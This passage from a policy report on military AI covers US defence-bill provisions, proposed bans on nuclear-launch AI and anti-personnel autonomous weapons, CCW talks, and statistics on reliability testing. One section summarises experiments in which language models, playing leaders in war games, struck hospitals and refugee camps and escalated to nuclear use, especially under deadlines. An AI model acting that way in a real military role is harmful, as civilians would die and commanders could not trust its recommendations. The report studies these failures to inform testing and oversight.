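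The House of Representatives took another intermediate approach. Its version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists target development and engagement recommendation among the uses the bill covers. Congress would require the guidelines but let the Pentagon decide what they contain, which does little to guarantee that they are strict. But the House wording clearly covers the launcher-finding tool, which a rule for autonomous weapons would not cover.

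### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further and put requirements into the text of its bill for the 2027 fiscal year. As Liang describes the version of June 2026, it contains these main items:

- Human judgement: the Pentagon would have to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it already uses in Directive 3000.09, and design systems so that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for force.
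- Means of intervention: operators must be able to supervise a system and to step in or stop it, with a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- Records: systems must give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- Test criteria: the bill would turn the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's operational testing office, would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
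- Incident repository: the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nuclear launch: the bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Bloomberg Law also reports a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, though Liang finds the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

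The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The records and the repository may be its most useful items, because an inspector can check whether a log has the required entries. The testing item depends on money, and the Pentagon's own budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds. An office that small might well approve systems on thin evidence or become a bottleneck.

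Most of the text comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also took substantial parts from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly's bill would require means of supervision and intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could design a missile with no data link and then argue that intervention isn't appropriate for it. His certification rule is much tighter. The Pentagon couldn't field a weapon that selects and engages targets without supervision until an independent team had tried to jam, spoof and manipulate it and the testing director had then certified it. Testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update or change in the operating environment.

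Schiff's bill is even stricter when communications fail, allowing an unmanned weapon to engage only targets that an authorised person has already selected. Supporters of autonomous weapons would object that jamming is common in modern war and that operating despite it is one of the main reasons to buy such weapons. That is a serious objection, and the committee's fail-safe requirement is much less strict. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to forbid using AI to target nuclear weapons as well as to launch them, but the committee left that out.

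In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, written for ARI, Rocco welcomed the Senate draft, including its reviews of AI models and its privacy assessments. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust limits in the final bill. Those who put adoption first would find more to like in the House version, which according to the House Armed Services Committee contains a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but considers the House version friendlier to industry and the Senate version sometimes more rigid.

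The Senate committee passed its bill 18 to 9, and the House committee passed its own 44 to 12 (MeriTalk). On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its version (BillTrack50, 2026). The House committee released a compromise text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), which both chambers have to approve before it goes to Trump. The June items are therefore what one committee wanted, and negotiators may have changed or dropped any of them.

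Advocates like the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. The compromise version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also carries a water bill and a forestry bill. The yearly cycle makes statutory limits less permanent, since Congress can amend them in the next year's bill, though only through a recorded, public process. The cycle also gives Congress regular leverage over officials. The Senate version withholds their travel money until they deliver overdue plans and reports, and Congress could do the same until someone builds an incident repository.

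A statute is still a poor place to set a number such as the maximum daily nominations at one headquarters, because Congress doesn't know how many officers are on shift. Kelly's bill has a better method for technical standards. It would give the testing director 18 months to set and publish benchmarks for reliability, security and how well people and machines work together. The same method would work for the cap on nominations. Congress could require every targeting unit to set and record a cap, and let the commander who has to staff the checks choose the number.

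## Uses that might be ruled out altogether

Most limits on military AI, like the cap on daily nominations, need someone to adjust them to the circumstances. But many governments and campaigners want to ban a few uses outright. The main candidates are letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and mass surveillance of a state's own population.

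### Prohibitions and standards

A prohibition, such as "do not drive above 50", allows no exceptions, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", states what matters and leaves someone to judge each case. The law of war contains both. In 1995 states added a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. A commander bound by it may not use such a laser even if blinding ten soldiers would spare a village. The rule of proportionality is a standard, because it requires commanders to weigh harm against benefit.

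Prohibitions are easier to check than standards, because an inspector only has to establish whether the act happened. They are also harder to erode, because an official who wants an exception has to ask for one openly, while a standard can gradually loosen from case to case without any change to its wording. People also write prohibitions in advance, when they have more time to think than an officer with four minutes to decide.

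The case for standards is that a prohibition also rules out beneficial uses that fit its description. Standards also adapt better to new technology. "Reasonable care" worked for cars as well as it had for horses, but a ban that describes today's drones may not cover the weapons of the next decade.

Whether to ban a use or judge it case by case depends largely on how often it does harm. Suppose units propose a use 100 times, and officers judging each proposal stop four in five of the harmful ones and allow all the good ones. If 95 of the proposals are harmful, the officers allow 19 harmful uses and only five good ones, so a ban looks better. If five are harmful, the officers allow one of them, and a ban would block 95 good uses to stop it. A ban may still be worthwhile if that one harmful use is a nuclear launch.

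Some texts are worded as prohibitions but work as standards. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, would have states refrain from acquiring any such weapon that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). Someone would have to judge whether each weapon meets that test, much as happens in legal weapons reviews already.

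### The decision to launch a nuclear weapon

The argument for a ban runs like this:

1. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile.
2. Nobody can show beforehand that an AI system would decide well, because engineers have no real missile attacks to test it on, only simulations and false alarms.
3. Waiting for a human decision costs little, because a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack.
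4. No likely benefit therefore justifies the risk in any case, and nobody needs the freedom to make exceptions.

A false alarm in September 1983 illustrates the second point. Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Software trained to rely on the satellite data might well have passed the warning on.

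The third premise is the weakest. A state whose forces might not survive a first strike could see automatic retaliation as its best deterrent. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this, although by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to send the launch order. Leaders can deter an attack in much the same way by giving officers in protected sites advance authority to retaliate. This is also dangerous, but it leaves the decision with people who can doubt what their instruments show.

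The proposed ban with the widest support is on letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision when they met in Lima in November 2024. Their statement was political and did not define control or provide for inspections. The Senate committee's nuclear clause would put a similar limit into US law.

Both texts address only the decision itself and do not limit how AI shapes everything before it. A president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a warning. If software reports an attack and recommends a response, the president formally decides but has little else to go on. If the warning system raises one false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once a century, ten of every eleven alarms are false.

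Banning AI from early warning would probably be a mistake, since a program that recognised sunlight on clouds would have helped Petrov. A narrower rule could let AI analyse sensor data but forbid anyone to treat its output as confirmation of an attack. People would have to confirm the attack with a different kind of sensor, such as radar, and read it without the same software. Using AI to plan targets in peacetime is less worrying, because officers have months to check the plan. Using it to revise the plan during a crisis raises the same problem as early warning, because officers would have little time to check the result.

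### Autonomous weapons aimed at people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps its victims, wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using any that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would extend to weapons whose target profile, the pattern their sensors look for, represents a person. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. The argument is roughly:

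1. Whether soldiers may attack a person depends on what that person is doing. The law protects an enemy who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and it protects civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
2. A weapon that fires at a target profile is likely to miss such changes. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations.
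3. The weapons would also spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only as a last resort, and a weapon that fires on detection can't meet that condition.

Human soldiers also shoot people who are surrendering, sometimes out of fear, and a machine can wait before firing. Russia's delegate made a broader version of this objection at a September meeting, saying that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce humanitarian harm and that there is no convincing case for new prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The delegate offered no evidence, but software may well get better at recognising surrender, and a ban would remain in force after it did.

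The risk that these weapons will spread seems the more lasting reason for a ban, because better software would not remove it. A cheap weapon that accurately kills people of a given description would be very useful to a death squad.

The ICRC's other prohibition covers weapons whose effects a commander cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The experts' July draft contained it, and the ICRC asked states to keep it. Hardly anyone defends such weapons in principle, but predictability is a matter of degree. A drone that hunts military radars for 20 minutes inside a five-kilometre square is fairly predictable, even if nobody knows which radar it will hit. A drone that roams a region for three days is much less predictable. The cases in between require judgement, so this prohibition is a general standard unless states add limits on area and time.

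The ICRC would limit the autonomous weapons it would not ban to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target only while it carries them, and it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

These definitions are difficult to apply to a ship's automatic gun. Suppose the crew sets it to fire at any small, fast boat that comes within four kilometres, and some of those boats have people aboard. The target profile represents a boat, so the proposed ban on targeting people would probably not apply, even though people would die. The restriction to targets that are military by nature would allow the gun to fire at a naval attack craft but not at a fishing boat packed with explosives, which may be the boat the crew fears most but is a military target only because of how the attackers use it.

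The time available for a decision is a better basis for drawing the line. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers four kilometres in 13 seconds, while a boat at 40 knots needs more than three minutes. An officer can usually decide about one boat in that time. With 20 boats the officer has under ten seconds for each, but could identify the whole formation as hostile and allow the gun to fire only at that formation. The chair of the expert group, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, distinguishes in another United Nations transcript between a specific formation identified by personnel and a category from which the system chooses its own targets. Allowing the gun to fire at one identified formation appears to fall outside the group's definition of an autonomous weapon, while setting it to fire at any fast boat falls within it. A navy could allow automatic fire at missiles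 but require an officer to identify boats before the gun fires at them.

### What states have agreed on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has supported action on lethal autonomous weapons by large majorities. Its disarmament committee approved a first resolution on them in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025, the committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

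On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and several of the states most able to build these weapons oppose a treaty.

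The CCW could produce binding rules, but its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report containing a definition and agreed elements for a future instrument. Austria complained to the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that "must" in the text reflects obligations each state already has, which would mean the report contains no new prohibition.

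Two months later the parties met in Geneva for a review conference, which could have ordered treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 21 November the conference agreed to less than either proposal. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, like those in existing declarations on responsible military AI, and Russia argued that existing law is enough.

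Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners said states had merely postponed the problem. The campaigners seem closer to right about prohibitions, since states have yet to accept a new one. But the agreed definition is progress, because negotiators can't draft a ban until they know what it covers. The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did with the mine ban. Its rules could be stricter, but they would bind only the countries that chose to join.

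### Mass surveillance of a state's own population

One argument for banning mass surveillance outright is that a state can use it to intimidate the people who would judge whether it is justified. Judges, journalists and opposition politicians normally help to correct abuses of power, but a state that watches everyone is also watching them. A flat ban would not depend on anyone having the courage to oppose the state in a particular case.

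The objection is that security services sometimes have to look for people whose names they don't know. Suppose a counterintelligence unit buys location data on a million phones and searches for a pattern, such as repeated night visits to three air bases. The software flags all 20 phones that belong to spies, but it also flags one in a thousand of the others, or about 1,000 people. Catching the spies is a real benefit, but about 98% of the people the unit then investigates have done nothing wrong.

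A ban on "mass surveillance" would not settle whether a unit may search a million people's records for spies, because officials could call this a targeted search and critics could call it a search of a million people, both accurately. A more precise rule would forbid a unit to search the records of people in its own country whom it does not already suspect, unless a court has approved the search. The rule would cover purchased data and would apply whatever the analyst intended.

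A rule that allows pattern searches only with a court's approval sets a required procedure rather than a ban. That is probably right, since some of these searches are worth running. A flat ban suits narrower acts, such as scoring citizens for loyalty or tracking people because they attended a lawful protest, for which it is hard to think of a justified exception.

### Making a prohibition hold

A ban needs a definition that people can't avoid by relabelling a weapon. In den Bosch told the experts that their definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on its purpose or primary function. An attack drone would therefore still count if its manufacturer called it a reconnaissance aircraft with an extra mode. But the definition also includes a gun with an automatic setting that its crew never uses, so a ban on everything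 within it would cover many existing defences. The ICRC's proposed ban avoids this by covering only systems "designed or used" to target people.

Somebody also has to be able to verify compliance. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update could stop a drone from waiting for approval. Foreign inspectors would need to see code and engagement logs, which few armed forces would show to an enemy. A state can check its own forces much more easily. Legislators with security clearances can examine nuclear launch procedures, and a court can compare a unit's searches with those the court approved. For now, domestic law is therefore a more dependable way to prohibit uses of software than promises between rival states.

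Whether to keep to a ban that an enemy ignores depends on what is banned. There is no good reason to copy an enemy that automates its nuclear launches, because a second automated system only adds another way for a war to start by accident. A rival's surveillance of its own citizens also creates no military need to do the same at home. Autonomous weapons aimed at people are different, because an army that gives them up could lose soldiers, or a battle, to one that has not.

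Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. The *Rolling Text* offered a partial answer by letting states keep a minimum number of forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. That would help an army defend itself, but it wouldn't satisfy one that wants to use the same weapons in return. A ban on police use of these weapons, and on selling them to armed groups, would face much less pressure to match a rival, and states could agree on it while still disagreeing about the weapons' use in war.

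## What counts as evidence that a system is reliable enough

An AI system that law and policy allow can still do great harm if it doesn't work. Reliability is the probability that a particular version of a system will do a stated task, to a stated standard, in stated conditions. For the launcher-finding tool, a reliability claim might be: "On daytime drone images of paved roads in clear weather, version 4 flags at least 95% of missile launchers and at most 5% of other vehicles." A tester can check that claim, but it doesn't cover night, snow or version 5. A supplier who promises only that the tool is "95% accurate" is claiming much less, because the promise doesn't specify the version or the conditions.

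### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Testers describe a detector with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of launchers that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of other vehicles that it does not flag. Suppose both are 95%. Of the 10,000 vehicles that the headquarters scans in a day, 100 are launchers, and the tool flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are right.

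The overall accuracy figure doesn't show this. The tool classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so it is 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. An officer who hears "95% accurate" could easily think that 95 of every 100 flagged vehicles are launchers.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how rare launchers are. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of launchers and lorries, 95% of the flags would be right. If the enemy withdrew all but ten launchers, fewer than 2% would be right, even though the tool hadn't changed. Testers therefore have to report both rates and work out the share of correct flags for the traffic the unit expects. With one launcher per 100 vehicles, a tool needs a specificity of about 99.9% for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

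Engineers can usually raise specificity by making the tool flag only vehicles it scores as very likely launchers, but this lowers sensitivity. A stricter setting might produce 300 flags a day, 90 of them correct. The headquarters would then miss five more launchers and wrongly suspect 285 fewer vehicles. If a flag only leads to a closer look by drone, the looser setting may be better. If a strike can follow within minutes, the stricter setting is probably better, though that also depends on what a missed launcher could hit. Testing can't determine which errors matter more, so a commander has to decide that before testers can say whether the tool passes.

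An average error rate can also hide where the errors fall. If 800 of the 9,900 other vehicles are buses and the tool flags half of them, buses account for 400 of the 495 false flags, and the error rate for everything else is about 1%. A tester who reported only the 5% average would leave out the tool's most dangerous fault.

### How many trials it takes

A test record with no failures puts only an upper limit on a system's failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. About 300 trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 support "under 0.1%". If one failure occurs, testers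 need about 475 trials in total, instead of 300, to support "under 1%".

Each trial of the tool's sensitivity needs a launcher. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of launchers, the tool would have to detect all of 300 launchers in realistic surroundings, which is more than many armies could assemble. Photographing one launcher 300 times doesn't help much, because a tool that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. Testers usually turn to simulation instead. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. But a simulator includes only the conditions its programmers thought of, so some trials have to use real vehicles on real roads.

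Someone who wants to field systems quickly could fairly object that no human analyst has to pass 3,000 trials. The natural comparison is with the staff who do the job now, working on the same pictures. Few armed forces have probably measured their analysts' error rates this carefully, so the analysts would need to be tested too. There is also a reason to hold software to a higher standard than analysts, who tend to make different mistakes from one another. If the tool mistakes a bus for a launcher, every headquarters using the same version will make the same mistake.

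The 3/n rule also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, and in war they often won't. Browne and Bailey give the example of a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain that struggles in jungle. The desert trials are still good evidence about deserts, but testers have to count trials from zero again for the jungle.

Enemy deception is worse, because the enemy looks for the cases that fail. If a striped tarpaulin hides a launcher from the tool, 3,000 trials without a failure are very weak evidence that it is reliable if none of them included tarpaulins, since the enemy can cover every launcher the same way. The failure rate could then rise from under 0.1% to nearly 100% in a week.

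A model update weakens the evidence too because, strictly speaking, the new version has not been through any trials. Rerunning the old test images will catch many new faults, but if engineers tune a tool against the same images for years, it will do well on those images and not necessarily on others. Requiring a full field trial after every security patch would discourage units from installing patches. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed test after every change, add some new images each time, and repeat the field trial whenever the model itself changes. This fits badly with Hegseth's aim of getting new models to the forces within 30 days of release. Testers would have to run 100 trials a day to reach 3,000 by then, and would have no time to fix any faults they found.

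### Testing from requirement to field use

Test and evaluation starts before there is a system to test, when someone writes a requirement that specifies the task, the conditions, the acceptable error rates and what counts as a failure. Testers should help write it, because they know which claims they will be able to check. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon's weapons test policy require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies, repeated testing as a system develops, and continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

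Laboratory tests come next. Engineers run the tool on images it has never seen and sort the results by vehicle type, weather, camera and angle. They have to keep every image of the test vehicles and places out of the training data, because a tool trained on one photograph of a lorry may simply recognise the same lorry in another. This is the cheapest stage at which to find a fault, but good results here are only weak evidence that the tool is reliable, as is a single good demonstration outdoors. Browne and Bailey point out that a system can reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technological maturity, which means a working prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

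The field trial includes the people who will use the tool. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that evaluations in targeting should cover the whole arrangement of model, data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work. This seems right, because a headquarters acts on what its officers pass to the commander, and all of these factors affect how many of the tool's errors the officers catch. Testers could hide known launchers in ordinary traffic and run the headquarters at wartime speed, with the tool on some shifts and without it on others. They would then count how many of the launchers the officers reported to the commander, and how many buses they reported as launchers.

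Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians and their surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. Faster checking could protect civilians if officers used the saved time for more checks. But the figure measures speed, so it doesn't show that the assistant was reliable. It could have saved the same amount of time while getting more answers wrong.

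In an adversarial test, a separate team tries to make the system fail. The team gets time, money and knowledge of the tool, and tries decoys, paint, jamming and false data. It should report which attacks worked and the resources each one required. An average over all attacks isn't useful, because an enemy can repeat the one that works best. If the team finds no successful attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard it tried, and a failed attempt by two people in one afternoon is very weak evidence.

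Monitoring after fielding checks whether the earlier results still hold. False flags are fairly easy to count because someone looks at the flagged vehicles, but missed launchers are much harder. With the 95% tool, 9,410 vehicles a day go unflagged and only five of them are launchers, so an officer who rechecked 300 at random would usually find none. The army could instead drive its own mock launchers through the area and count how many the tool flags. It should also decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the tool, since a unit that depends on the tool will find reasons to keep it.

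### What changes with language models and agents

A general-purpose language model has many possible uses, so no single requirement can cover them all. The same model might summarise reports and rank targets, and summarising well is poor evidence that it will rank targets well. Testers have to evaluate each use separately, even if the software is identical.

Draft plans are also harder to score than flags on vehicles, which are either right or wrong, because a plan can be sensible in most respects and unlawful in one. Experts are too slow to grade thousands of plans, and a second language model that grades them may miss the same errors as the first. Answers change with the wording of a question, and sometimes between runs of the same question, so testers need several phrasings and several runs of each. The test material may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a good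 score partly reflects memory.

Small error rates add up over the many steps of an agent's task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time, if errors are independent. Reaching 95% requires about 99.9% accuracy per step. The actual success rate may be higher, because a good agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes, or lower, because one early mistake can cause errors in every later step. Testers therefore have to score whole tasks, preferably in a copy of the network where the agent can do no damage, and record everything the agent changed as well as whether it finished.

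### Experiments on language models in military roles

Models are good at refusing requests that are obviously criminal. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models on 322 requests that plainly violate the law of war, such as one asking how to disguise combatants as civilians. The requests were based on the 161 customary rules that the ICRC has identified, and were sent without follow-up questions. Three language models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Mistral Large refused least often, at 88.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request. By the 3/n rule, refusing all 322 requests is evidence only that the failure rate is under about 1%, and only for requests this blunt.

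A harder test is whether a model avoids crimes nobody asked for. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had six copies of a model play the leaders of six invented countries in an air war. Each leader could choose three actions in each of 14 turns, from a list of 30 that included 15 strikes. Five of the strikes hit purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 games with each of three models. At least one leader struck a civilian target in 16.7% of the games with Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o, and 66.7% of those with Llama 3.1. Drinkall also used past conflicts to estimate the expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, which rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

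GPT-4o, which was in both studies, refused 98.8% of the criminal requests, yet its leaders attacked civilians in a third of the games. A model's refusals are therefore weak evidence of how it will choose when the crime is one option on a list. The exact rates in the games deserve less weight. Each game gave a model about 250 chances to go wrong, no human players faced the same list, and Drinkall concedes that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. With only 30 games per model, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

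Newer models do better, but their results vary by model and terrain. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and language models graded the decisions against them. Legal compliance ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, one of three small models run on a laptop. Small models matter because a unit that has lost its data link may have no other kind available. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 0.85 to 0.64. The three grading models were also among the nine tested, so the order near the top is open to doubt, but the gap between large and small models is too wide for this to explain.

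Other experiments test for escalation. The landmark early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models in the Rivera study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in simulated conflicts, and that most of the models showed violent or nuclear escalation in rare cases.

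In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had tried only the games without a deadline would have found it restrained, even passive. The deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference, and a game with a winner may itself reward escalation. But the difference is large enough that nobody should accept a crisis-planning tool that has been tested only without deadlines.

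The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested how stable the models' answers are. It put many variants of 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 responses. Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model could recommend anything from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, though actual use stayed under 2% for every model. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others.

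Two staffs that asked such a model the same question a minute apart could get very different recommendations. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crises, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether a group of experts would have agreed more often.

| Study | Models tested |
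|---|---|
| Mavi and colleagues | o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick, and the small Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
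| Jensen and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B |

The models in the two 2025 studies are badly outdated, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced even the newest of their models in the table. A ministry shouldn't use these numbers to accept or reject a current model, particularly one that engineers have adapted for military work. But it could easily reuse the methods, because Payne published the code for the games, and Jensen and colleagues published their scenarios and prompts.

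### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon has cut the staff who would judge such evidence. The armed services run most operational tests of US weapons, but the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, approves their plans for major programmes and gives an independent opinion on whether the weapons work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to reduce its civilian staff.

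The oversight office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites GAO's review. The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 to 173, but the number per civilian post still rose from about two to nearly six. The oversight office also lost senior civilians whose rank had helped them deal with the military leaders of weapon programmes as equals.

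Shortly before, in fiscal 2024, the office had received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programmes that use a fast-track route to the field (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). By February 2026 it was overseeing just 15 of the roughly 110 fast-track programmes.

The Pentagon argues that the cuts save money, and GAO found that they streamlined some processes. GAO also found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Little might be lost if the office had mostly been duplicating the services' own tests, which will continue. But the people who want a weapon fielded will have more say over how hard its test should be. This probably affects AI systems most, because judging whether 3,000 simulated trials were realistic takes specialists, and an office with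 30 civilian posts can't employ many. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's separate office for overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

Outsiders can also see less of the evidence. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the test office has removed all its public reports from its website. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the conditions in which a tool fails could help an adversary defeat it. Congress could ask for the full results in classified form and a public summary of how many trials each system went through, in what broad conditions, and whether it met its requirement.

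## Human judgement over the use of force

Even when a system has passed every test, somebody has to settle how much of the decision to use force it may take over. Most governments that have published a position want people to keep some part in that decision, but they word that part differently, and a weapon that satisfies one wording may fail another.

### Four terms for the human role

The United States keeps to the flexible standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. This flexibility is reasonable for a rule that has to cover both ships' guns and drones, but it makes the standard very hard to fail. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, as saying that "ambiguity serves the interest of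 those deploying these systems".

Many other states and most campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". Forty-two states backed it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that most versions share: operators have training and clear information; they can intervene, and have enough time to understand what they are seeing before they do; tests have shown that the system is predictable and reliable; and a framework of accountability covers the system's whole life. The American wording doesn't guarantee time to intervene.

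Britain promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean supervising a weapon as it operates, or only setting its limits beforehand. The CCW's expert group has moved to a similar compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states want binding language to that effect.

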